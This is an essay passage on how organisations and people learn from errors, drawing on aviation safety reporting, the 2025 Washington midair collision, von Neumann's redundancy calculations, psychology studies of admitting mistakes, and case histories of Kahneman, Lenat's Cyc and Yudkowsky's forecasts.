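The FAA may not use these reports, or anything it learns from them, to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere. If radar shows that a pilot entered restricted airspace, for example, the FAA may record a violation even if she has reported it to NASA. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

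- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The case does not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. NASA (2021) lists independence as one of the system's principles because people have to trust whoever receives their reports.

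The FAA waives penalties for some pilots who report their violations because it considers a report a sign of "a constructive attitude", which it expects to prevent future violations. This reasoning resembles the claim that a good response to error is evidence of ability. But the FAA doesn't treat frequent errors as a good sign. A pilot with a recent violation on her record can have her licence suspended even if she reports the next one promptly, and reporting doesn't protect anyone whose mistake reveals incompetence.

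### How investigators treat an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It is independent of the FAA and can't punish anyone or write regulations. US law forbids using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though lawyers may use the facts its investigators collect. This rule does not protect pilots or companies from prosecution or from losing a licence.

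On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the Board issued two urgent recommendations in March 2025, questioned witnesses at a public hearing that summer, and met in January 2026 to agree on the probable cause and 50 further recommendations.

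*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by the Board's chair, Homendy (2026), describes several things that went wrong before the collision. An investigation that looked only for the last mistake would blame the helicopter crew, who twice told the controller that they could see the jet. But because of radio problems, the crew did not hear "circling" when the controller told them that the jet was circling to a different runway, or "pass behind that" when the controller later told them to pass behind it. The controller was responsible for 12 aircraft at the time. Even a helicopter flying exactly as the chart recommended would have had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet landing on that runway.

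The Board listed the FAA's failures first among the causes: the FAA had chosen the helicopter route, and had failed to review it or act on warnings about it. The Board also listed the crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. If it had blamed only the crew, the next crew would have flown the same route.

### Warnings before the 2025 collision

There had been plenty of warnings. The following table converts figures that Homendy gives for the area around the airport into yearly rates.

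| Type of event | Number per year |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | 18 |
| Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of a plane | 67 |
| Cockpit alarms telling pilots how to avoid another aircraft | 180 |
| Helicopters and planes within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of altitude | 4,680 |

These figures cover different years, and many of the events in the last row were probably harmless. Still, anyone relying only on pilots' reports would have greatly underestimated how often aircraft came close to each other.

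The FAA had access to most of this information. One of its computer systems flagged 874 events near the airport between 2022 and 2025. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, a group of local controllers proposed moving or closing the part of the route where the 2025 collision later happened. They also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused to add the marks because its rules allowed them only for hazards on the ground.

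Fear also kept some information hidden. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that a Board staff member said FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". These managers were making the same mistake as someone judging Edmondson's hospital units by their error rates. Some employees would speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

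The Army's pilots said they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet nobody in the helicopter crew's brigade had filed any hazard reports in the year before the collision. Homendy cites research in which pilots said they don't report because it takes effort, they fear the consequences or they doubt that anything will change, so removing the threat of punishment deals with only one of their reasons.

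Many helicopter operators also didn't know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, so they couldn't learn from these events. One operator changed its procedures after finding out. The Board has recommended that the FAA promptly tell everyone involved in such an event and create a public database of close encounters. It also wants the Army to ask its pilots why they don't report. We can't judge from this case how well reporting works in general, because investigators examined these systems only because a collision had happened.

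### Failures and successes in space launches

People tend to pay less attention to near misses than to disasters. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little about the foam problem. In January 2003 foam came off again and struck Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing the crew of seven. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. According to Design World, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches.

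Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) used the history of space launches to test whether organisations learn more from failure than from success. Their study, summarised in strategy+business's *Making the Most of Failure*, covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. They estimated that an organisation's past failures made its next launch less likely to fail, while its past successes had little effect.

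Organisations also seemed to remember failures for longer. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year they still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, an organisation loses half of what it learns from a failure in about six years, and half of what it learns from a success in about eight months. Desai's explanation is that a failure makes managers search for solutions and makes them more open-minded (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

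However, the method may produce this result even when nobody learns anything. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch study among several that predict the next outcome from the total numbers of past successes and failures. Consider an organisation whose launches go like this:

success, success, success, failure, success, success, failure

Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises, so each failure comes when the number of past successes is at its highest since the last failure. A statistical model that includes both totals will therefore tend to show that successes make the next failure more likely and that failures make it less likely, even if the outcomes are random. Totals that keep growing also make the usual significance tests unreliable. When the researchers applied the method to 1,000 sets of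 random data, most of the sets showed "significant" learning from failure.

They then turned to records of liver transplants in the United States. The standard method again showed learning from failure, but only about half as much as it showed in random data made to resemble the same records. So they used a simpler test on 111,619 transplants, checking whether a patient's death within a day of surgery made the next patient at the same centre safer. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was instead about 70% higher than usual, perhaps because the centre was going through a bad period.

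This test would miss slow learning, such as a change of procedure a year later. The researchers also did not reanalyse the launch data. Madsen and Desai gave older experience less weight, which may reduce the problem of growing totals but not necessarily the other problem. Their result is therefore weak evidence that organisations learn more from failure than from success. The same doubt applies to the study of 71 heart surgeons, who seemed to learn more from their own successes.

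The result, if right, concerns how much an organisation gains from each failure, not how good the organisation is. Desai advises managers to study small failures and near misses before a large failure happens, but he does not recommend seeking out failure.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

An organisation can also protect itself from errors that its members will keep making. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how in lectures on computers and idealised nerve cells, which he later wrote up as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He treated error as "an essential part of the process", to be designed for like the machine's logic. His basic method was to give the same task to three machines and accept the majority answer.

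The same calculation works for people. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or if all three do, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%. Together they are wrong only 2.8% of the time. For any individual error rate *η*, the rate for the majority is

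3η² − 2η³

| Each judge's error rate | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |

Voting helps most when the judges are already good. It doesn't help when they are only guessing, and when they are usually wrong, it makes a wrong decision even more likely.

The calculation holds only if the judges err independently. If all their errors have a shared cause, such as the same faulty document, the majority errs 10% of the time, just like one judge. If half of each judge's errors have a shared cause, the majority errs about 5.8% of the time, and about two-fifths of the benefit of using three judges is lost.

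Safeguards are often less independent than they look. Just before the Washington collision, the controller noticed the danger and asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, and he again left them to keep clear of it. His check relied on what the crew saw, so it could not reveal the mistake if they were looking at the wrong plane. Edmondson's paper opens with the case of a patient who was receiving the wrong drug while recovering from heart surgery. At least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care before a nurse noticed. If each of the six had checked the drug independently and missed such errors 10% of the time, all six would miss only one error in a million. In practice, someone who sees a drug already in use may assume that a colleague has checked it.

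Whoever or whatever counts the votes can also make mistakes. If the count itself goes wrong with probability *ε*, the error rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, and their majority vote is miscounted 1% of the time, the result is wrong about 3.7% of the time. In a long calculation, where each result feeds into the next, miscounts must happen less than one-sixth of the time. Otherwise, errors build up until the final answer is no better than a coin toss.

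Von Neumann's first general design was even more demanding. Each part had to fail less than 0.73% of the time, and every extra step in the calculation roughly tripled the number of parts, which he called impractical. His second design sends each message along a large bundle of wires and treats it as "yes" if nearly all of them are active. Further parts regularly correct the few wires that disagree. If the parts are reliable enough to begin with, adding wires can make the chance of a wrong answer as small as the designer likes.

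### Whether safeguards are part of intelligence

Von Neumann was partly thinking of the brain. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to affect his nerve cells, and still think, speak and walk. Any answer must involve some way of coping with errors in individual cells. We don't regard that as an aid to the brain's intelligence from outside, since the brain couldn't think without it. (Von Neumann's own theory doesn't fully explain it. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, he was unhappy that it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.)

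A committee's judgement consists only of how it combines its members' opinions, so if members check each other's work and vote independently, those practices are part of how the committee thinks. If a group can be intelligent at all, its intelligence should include how well it catches its own mistakes.

People who defend safeguards in medicine usually justify them on the grounds that doctors are human and will make mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Inevitable Mistakes, Avoidable Harm* explains double and triple checks this way. On this view, a safeguard improves results without making the doctors themselves less prone to error. Similarly, the majority vote of three judges who each err 10% of the time can be wrong less often than a single judge who errs 5% of the time, even though the single judge is more accurate than any of the three.

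One way to decide between these views is to ask what happens when a person leaves. A judge who leaves the panel goes back to being wrong 10% of the time, so the panel's low error rate was not evidence of that judge's ability. The panel's safeguards are evidence of its designer's ability, because she had to work out which mistakes the judges were likely to make and how to keep them from making the same mistakes as each other, and she could do this again somewhere else.

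Building safeguards doesn't imply high ability at the task itself. A forgetful pilot has more reason to write herself a checklist than one with an excellent memory. The checklist may show that she understands her weakness, but people who score high on intelligence tests are no better than others at seeing their own biases. We therefore can't assume that someone who guards well against error would also do well on an intelligence test, or the reverse.

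If we count safeguards as intelligence, it matters where we count the errors. When the three judges each err 10% of the time, at least one of them will be wrong in 27% of cases, but the panel's verdict will be wrong in only 2.8%. The judges' individual votes will contain far more errors than the work of the single judge who errs 5% of the time, even though the panel's verdicts are more reliable. Similarly, a programmer who tests her code carefully will have a longer list of known mistakes than a colleague who never tests his, but her customers will probably find fewer.

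## Surveys of how people judge those who were wrong

The careful programmer's long list of known mistakes will help her career only if her employer understands that it came from her care. Psychologists have mostly studied how people judge others' mistakes by asking them to rate imaginary scientists. Respondents tend to think better of scientists who admit an error than of those who deny it. But these ratings measure how able a person seems, which may differ from how able they are.

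### Scientists whose findings fail

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 psychology researchers about two scientists, one whose results are "boring but certain" and one whose results are "exciting but uncertain". The adults tended to consider the first scientist smarter and the second more creative. Far more researchers chose the first as the better scientist, although they expected the second to find and keep a job more easily. Ebersole and colleagues think that scientists who are not frequently wrong aren't being ambitious enough, but their respondents didn't treat unreliable results as a sign of intelligence.

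The same people also read about "Researcher X", who had published an interesting result. They rated X's ability and ethics from −6 (one of the worst researchers ever) to +6 (one of the best), and then rated X again after each of eight possible events. Most of the events involved a replication, a repeat of a study to check whether the result recurs. The table shows how four events changed the adults' ratings.

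| What happened next | Ability (*d*) | Ethics (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicated the result | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| X failed to replicate it and published the failure | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| X failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

As in the training studies, *d* is measured in standard deviations. For the first ratings of X's ability, one standard deviation was about 2 points, so a *d* of 0.26 is a rise of roughly half a point and a *d* of −0.50 is a fall of about one point.

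X's ratings rose as much when X published the failure as when another researcher confirmed the result, even though the failure made respondents think the result less likely to be true. When another researcher's replication failed, X's ratings fell, especially if X criticised the replication. They rose if X agreed that the original result might be wrong or ran another study to find out why the results differed. The psychology researchers gave similar answers but were more forgiving when X moved on without checking.

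These ratings suggest that people see a good response to error as a sign of ability. They are weaker evidence that anyone gets credit for the error itself. A researcher who repeats her own study and publishes the failure has done extra work and been honest about it. In none of the eight events did X repeat the study and get the same result, which respondents might have rated even higher. Respondents also saw honest and evasive reactions one after another, so they could easily guess which ones deserved approval.

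People who see only one outcome can be much harsher. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, gave each participant one invented news article about an attempt to replicate a psychologist's experiment. Participants thought the psychologist less competent if the attempt had failed than if it had succeeded. The effect size (*d*) was 0.98 among 266 adults and 0.66 among 252 students. They judged male and female psychologists similarly.

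Part of this gap must come from the benefit of a successful replication, since the experiment had no neutral version. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues also left out participants who misremembered the outcome, so the effect on casual readers may be smaller. They didn't vary the psychologist's response, a factor that made a large difference to the ratings of Researcher X.

### The damage scientists expect

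Scientists may avoid admitting errors because they expect the reaction to be worse than it is. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, tested this on 281 scientists who had published research. About half imagined that a finding of their own, which they were proud of, had twice failed to replicate, and that the researchers who tried had blogged that it was probably false. The rest imagined the same happening to someone else's finding. In each group, some read that the original scientist had commented "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and others read that the scientist still thought the effect was real.

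Participants then answered 15 questions, such as whether they would suspect the scientist of questionable practices or avoid working with them. Those who had imagined their own finding predicted how other scientists would answer. The table gives the average damage to the scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

| Whose finding failed | Admitted being wrong | Did not admit it |
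|---|---|---|
| Their own | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Another scientist's | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Scientists judged others less harshly when they admitted an error than when they refused to. Admitting it mostly improved scientists' opinion of the original study and of the person as a scientist, and made little difference to whether they wanted to work with that person. Scientists who imagined their own finding failing expected more damage overall and thought admitting the error would hardly matter.

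Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage from a failed replication. However, they compared one group's predictions of what other scientists would think with another group's reports of what they themselves would think. If people describe themselves as fairer than they are, the predictions could still be right. Many participants also came through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been especially active. Because every participant read about a failure, the study can't show that admitting an error leaves a reputation undamaged. It only suggests that refusing to admit the error does more damage.

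Imagined scenarios leave out much of what matters in real disputes. Colleagues usually know a scientist's earlier work, and some may be competing for the same job or grant. Ebersole and his colleagues point out that criticising a replication might not hurt a scientist if the other team had a conflict of interest. People may also be more generous to an imagined scientist than to a real one whose mistake wasted a year of their work.

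### Why people also value consistency

People often stick to what they said first, which is puzzling if admitting an error makes a good impression. The economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011) offer an explanation in *Preferences for Consistency*. In their model, a person chooses twice between two options, red and blue, only one of which is right for her. A strong person knows the right option from the start. A weak person gets an unreliable clue before each choice, and the second clue is at least as reliable as the first. Everyone wants to choose correctly and to appear strong.

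Strong people never switch, so anyone who does switch must be weak. A weak person whose clues conflict may therefore repeat her first choice to hide her weakness, even if she now thinks it is probably wrong. She will do so if

αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

where *α* is the share of people who are strong, *l* is the chance that her first choice is right given both clues, and *β* is the value she places on a reputation for strength, if choosing correctly is worth 1. Suppose her first clue is right 60% of the time and her second 70%. When they conflict, her first choice has about a 39% chance of being right, so the right-hand side is 0.22. If half of all people are strong, she will repeat her first choice as long as *β* is at least 0.43.

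In Li's model of consultants, even able people start with imperfect information, so they sometimes have to change their minds. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, strong people never need to change theirs, so consistency always looks good. Falk and Zimmermann note, however, that sticking to an old opinion can look rigid or even stupid when circumstances have clearly changed.

Their first experiment measured actual ability as well as perceived ability. Sixty-four people estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, after looking at each for a minute. They knew the number was the same in both (it was 233). Each of 32 evaluators then chose one of two people for a similar third task, and earned more if that person did it well. The evaluators knew only how far apart each person's two estimates were, and 75% chose the person with the smaller gap.

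Another 72 people made the same estimates without evaluators. Their two estimates differed by 54 on average, compared with 17 for people who knew that an evaluator would see the gap. Among those without evaluators, people with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.43. Among those with evaluators, the correlation was not significant. Many of them had presumably made their second estimate match their first, which doesn't require any skill. For example, someone could answer 150 both times and be off by 83 each time.

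The evaluators therefore relied on consistency, a clue that would have been useful if nobody had known they were looking at it. Even the correlation of 0.43 is partly arithmetic. If both answers should be the same, a gap of 60 between them means the two errors add up to at least 60. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) concludes that consistency is associated with skill, but this applies most clearly to tasks where the right answer stays the same and people have no reason to fake consistency.

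A second experiment in the 2011 paper suggests that the desire for consistency can make people less accurate. Fifty-four people looked at a bowl of 3,000 peas and earned more the closer their final estimate was to the true number. Twenty-eight of them wrote down a first estimate, which the experimenter recorded, and the other 26 wrote nothing. The experimenter then told everyone that the average estimate in an earlier group was 2,615, and that such averages are often quite accurate.

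People who had written down a first estimate made less use of this information. Only 28% of them gave a final estimate within 300 of the earlier group's average, compared with 54% of the others, and their final estimates were on average 512 peas further from the truth. This lost most of them money, since 23 of the 28 would have improved on their first estimate by answering 2,615. The sample was small, but Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, also report that writing down a first estimate makes final beliefs less accurate, which they attribute to an internal desire to be consistent.

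A committee that asks its members for their opinions early may therefore make a worse decision later. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project reacted slightly too little to news, by one of the tests. The effect might help explain this, since they had to record their first estimates.

### When a change of mind looks intelligent

The people who estimated the number of letters got no new information between their two estimates, so a different second answer suggested they were guessing. Researcher X, however, was responding to a new study. This may be why respondents admired X for accepting a failed replication, while evaluators avoided people whose estimates differed. Bezos has said that people who are right a lot change their minds even without new data, but an observer could easily mistake such a person for someone who is guessing.

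How people judge someone who changes their mind also seems to depend on whether anyone can show that the person was wrong. In an experiment in *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019), 311 people imagined that they were investors at a competition for new companies. They read that a founder had forgotten to include labour costs in his projected profits and that the moderator had pointed this out. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the founder's intelligence at 5.13 if he corrected the figure and 3.97 if he insisted that he was right, but they thought he was less confident if he corrected it. On matters of opinion, where nobody could show that either side was wrong, people who changed their minds seemed less intelligent than people who did not.

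John and colleagues also studied a real competition in which 20 of 84 founders gave way when investors contradicted them. They report that these founders were 5.87 times more likely to reach the final, but this figure is an odds ratio. It implies that 11 of the 20 reached the final (55%), compared with 11 of the other 64 (17%), so they were about three times as likely to reach it. The founders who gave way may also have had better companies.

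Three researchers have alleged data fraud in four studies led by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote this paper, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research*. The allegations concern other studies, but they are a further reason not to rely on this one until an independent team has repeated it.

### Doubts that stay private

Scientists who lose confidence in their own work rarely say so publicly. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which began after the psychologist Dana Carney said publicly that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported. The project invited other psychologists to write similar statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes, and received 13.

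Julia Strand reported that people needed less effort to understand speech in a noisy recording if they could see a circle that changed with the volume. She later found that a timer error in her program had made people appear slower when there was no circle. Christopher Chabris published evidence that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. He later wrote that he and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding unusual data and picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis.

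The project also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% were not sure. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible:

- 56% put it down to a mistake or poor judgement by the researchers.
- 52% mentioned questionable practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked.
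- 17% said that their loss of confidence was on the public record.

Those who had kept quiet could give more than one reason. Most said they did not feel sure enough (68%), and 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need correcting. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% worried about how others would see their loss of confidence, so fear for one's reputation is only part of the explanation. Daniel Kahneman is a well-known exception, having publicly admitted that he had trusted weak studies of priming, the influence of subtle cues on behaviour.

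The survey was not representative. It reached scientists through social media and mailing lists, and those with doubts about their own work may have been more willing to answer. But if we accept its figures, the fact that a scientist has never publicly admitted to losing confidence in a finding is only weak evidence that they have no doubts. Only about 7% of respondents had both lost confidence in a finding and said so publicly. Learning that a scientist has never made such an admission would therefore lower the chance that they have private doubts about a finding from 44% to about 39%.

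Rohrer and colleagues argue that because errors are so common, a scientist's willingness to admit them is not a reliable sign of how many the scientist makes. They suggest that an admission could be a credible sign that the scientist cares about getting things right, since admitting an error can hurt the scientist. But a scientist can care about accuracy without being able to achieve it. If scientists come to expect praise for admitting errors, even those who care little about accuracy will have a reason to do it. Admissions could then become less informative, as consistent estimates did once evaluators rewarded them.

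To find out whether scientists who admit their errors are more able, researchers would have to check whether those scientists' other findings replicate more often than those of colleagues who made similar errors and kept quiet. This would be difficult because those colleagues are hard to identify.

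## Case histories of failed research programmes and failed forecasts

A few well-known people have left detailed records of what they believed and when they changed their minds. Unlike surveys, which can't follow scientists for decades after they turn out to be wrong, these records can show what someone learned from a mistake, how long it took, and whether their later judgements were any better. The cases aren't a fair sample, because people remember striking mistakes better than dull ones.

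### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

It is hard to tell when a line of research has failed, because some look hopeless for years and then succeed. In two papers from 1970 and 1971, Popper's colleague Lakatos proposed a test for research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share core assumptions, which scientists protect by adjusting secondary ones. In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where their calculations had placed it.

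Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. They had made the same kind of adjustment for Uranus, but that one successfully predicted a new planet, Neptune. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and at least some of those predictions succeed. In a degenerating programme, scientists explain away failures without making new predictions that succeed.

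Lakatos thought scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover. For example, in 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit, and better measurements confirmed the mismatch. About a century later, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. But Lakatos expected supporters of a degenerating programme to admit how badly it was doing. "What is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk," he wrote. He also thought journals and funders could reasonably refuse to publish or fund their work.

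Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, also a philosopher of science, objected that scientists can't use a test like this to decide what to do. In *Against Method* (1975), he called Lakatos's standards a "verbal ornament". If a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme for as long as she likes, the test rules nothing out. If Lakatos had set a deadline of, say, ten years, it would have been arbitrary, and Prout's supporters would have missed any deadline that seemed sensible at the time.

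Feyerabend was right that no one can decide when to stop from a programme's record alone, but the record does change the odds that the programme is sound. Suppose a sound programme has a 20% chance each year of making a successful new prediction, and an unsound one has a 2% chance. A sound programme is then about 0.13 times (0.8¹⁰/0.98¹⁰) as likely as an unsound one to go ten years without a success. Someone who started with even odds should now think the programme only about 12% likely to be sound. Whether a 12% chance is worth pursuing depends on the reward and on what else the researcher could work on, so two people can agree about the record and reasonably disagree about whether to continue.

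### Kahneman and social priming

In the 1990s, several psychologists reported that subtle cues could change people's behaviour without their noticing. In a well-known 1996 paper, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked 30 students to unscramble sentences. Half the students were given sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These students then took about 8.3 seconds to walk down a corridor, compared with 7.3 seconds for the others. Other researchers reported that people did better at trivia questions after thinking about professors, and became more selfish after seeing reminders of money.

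Kahneman gave this research a chapter in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He acknowledged that readers might find the results hard to believe but told them that "disbelief is not an option".

Within months, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues published a repeat of the walking study with 120 participants, using automatic timers instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. Participants who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. In 2018, researchers at 23 laboratories reported a joint test of the professor effect on 4,493 people. The original paper had reported an improvement of about 13%, but the difference in the new data was 0.14 percentage points.

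Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues later reviewed 70 close replications of social priming studies. Of the 18 whose teams included at least one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did.

Defenders of priming replied that the effects depend on the setting and on the experimenter's skill. This could be true and would fit the difference between the two groups of replications. In Lakatos's terms, this reply would count as progress if the defenders used it to predict where the effects would appear and independent teams then found them there. A record of 0 out of 52 suggests that they were instead explaining away failures. This criticism doesn't apply to priming in general, since psychologists can easily show that people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor".

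In September 2012, less than a year after his book came out, Kahneman told priming researchers in an open email that he saw "a train wreck looming" and suggested that laboratories repeat each other's experiments. But he didn't withdraw his own claims until February 2017, when Ulrich Schimmack, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan published a blog post on the statistics behind the chapter. He replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies".

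A study is underpowered if it has too few participants to detect the effect reliably. With 15 people in each group, the walking study had just under a 20% chance of finding a moderate effect (*d* = 0.4). Kahneman explained that he had known the samples were small but had been impressed that so many studies agreed. He now realised that their agreement should have worried him. Even if priming is real and each study has a 50% chance of detecting it, ten studies will all succeed only about once in a thousand times. If ten published studies all report success, researchers have probably left failed studies unpublished, or tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

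Kahneman's first paper with Tversky, in 1971, was about researchers who trust small samples too much, yet he later wrote that he had failed to take in its message. He could recognise the mistake in other people's work and still make it himself, as research on the bias blind spot would lead us to expect.

He still thought that cues could influence behaviour, but no longer thought the effects were as large or reliable as his chapter had suggested. He took just over five years to say so, but he explained what was wrong with his reasoning as well as his conclusion.

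Kahneman's later judgements are harder to assess. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, repeats a finding that judges grant parole less often just before a meal break. Other researchers had pointed out ten years earlier that the order of the cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. But he handled a later challenge to his own work well. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. When Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising, the two men reanalysed the data together, with Mellers again refereeing. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among the least happy people.

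### Lenat and Cyc

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat learned from failure early in his career, but the lesson led him to a much larger failure. In the 1970s he wrote a program that discovered mathematical concepts but soon stopped producing interesting ones. Its successor, Eurisko, designed unusual fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it ran into similar limits. Lenat concluded that such programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

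Lenat's team expressed facts and rules in a logical language, and a program combined them to reach new conclusions. In one demonstration, a user searched a set of captioned photographs for someone smiling, and Cyc found one of a man watching his daughter take her first steps. The caption didn't mention a smile, but Cyc had rules that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people often smile.

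In 1986 Lenat estimated how much work the project would take. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay on the history of Cyc gives the eventual totals.

| | Lenat's estimate | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 250,000 | about 30 million |
| Years of work by one person | 350 | about 2,000 |

The project cost about $200 million. Lenat needed about 120 times as many rules as he had expected, and even then they did not do what he had hoped. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of rule-based AI, had predicted that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, with people helping only when it had difficulty. It never reached that point. When the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions, he found that Cyc still could not answer many of the simple ones.

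Lenat's company sold systems based on Cyc for decades, and the Cleveland Clinic used one to find patients for medical studies. But the programs that eventually answered everyday questions well were language models, which learn from huge amounts of text rather than from hand-written rules.

In 2016 Lenat told *MIT Technology Review* that Cyc was largely complete. Shortly before his death in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a paper arguing that language models are fluent but unreliable, and that developers should combine them with a system such as Cyc that can explain each step of its reasoning. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos counts Cyc among the worst failures in AI, and Liu concludes that it shows no sign of ever reaching its original goal.

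By Lakatos's test, Cyc was degenerating from the mid-1990s at the latest. Its most important prediction had failed, and Lenat responded by adding more rules. He accepted that common sense requires far more knowledge than he had thought, but for nearly 40 years he didn't accept that people might be unable to write it all down. Outsiders also found his progress hard to judge because most of the rules were private, so he didn't fully meet Lakatos's condition that supporters keep an honest public record.

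But Feyerabend could have used the history of AI to support his objection. When Lenat started Cyc in 1984, many researchers thought that neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, had failed. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on them, and a funder who strictly applied Lakatos's test at the time might have turned Hinton away. Lenat and Hinton each spent decades on an approach that most of their colleagues doubted, and their persistence despite failure could not have shown anyone that Hinton was the one who was right.

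### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about calibration, was one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. By 2022 he thought this was almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He based this partly on Yudkowsky's track record. The table gives Garfinkel's first five examples.

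| Date | What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | It didn't |
| 2001 | His small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It couldn't |
| 2008 | A few people with little computing power might build an AI that would suddenly transform the world | AI progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
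| Early 2010s | The chance of an AI catastrophe was around 50% | His arguments had too many gaps to justify such a high number |
| 2016 | Theorems about rational choice give strong reasons to worry about AI | Later analysis found that they reveal little about how AI systems will behave |

Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky, as far as he knew, had never publicly taken these mistakes into account when making new forecasts.

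Only the first two examples are clearly failed predictions. Whether the others failed depends on whether one accepts Garfinkel's view of the arguments or, for the 2008 forecast, of where AI was heading. Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked", wrote that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky, and gave a roughly 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

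One objection in the discussion was that a track record can't be judged from a selection of its failures. Suppose two forecasters make 100 predictions each, and one gets 10 wrong and the other 50. A critic could write an equally damning list of five failures for either of them. Garfinkel agreed that this method is normally unfair, but defended it in this case because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his successes, so readers had mostly seen the favorable side of his record.

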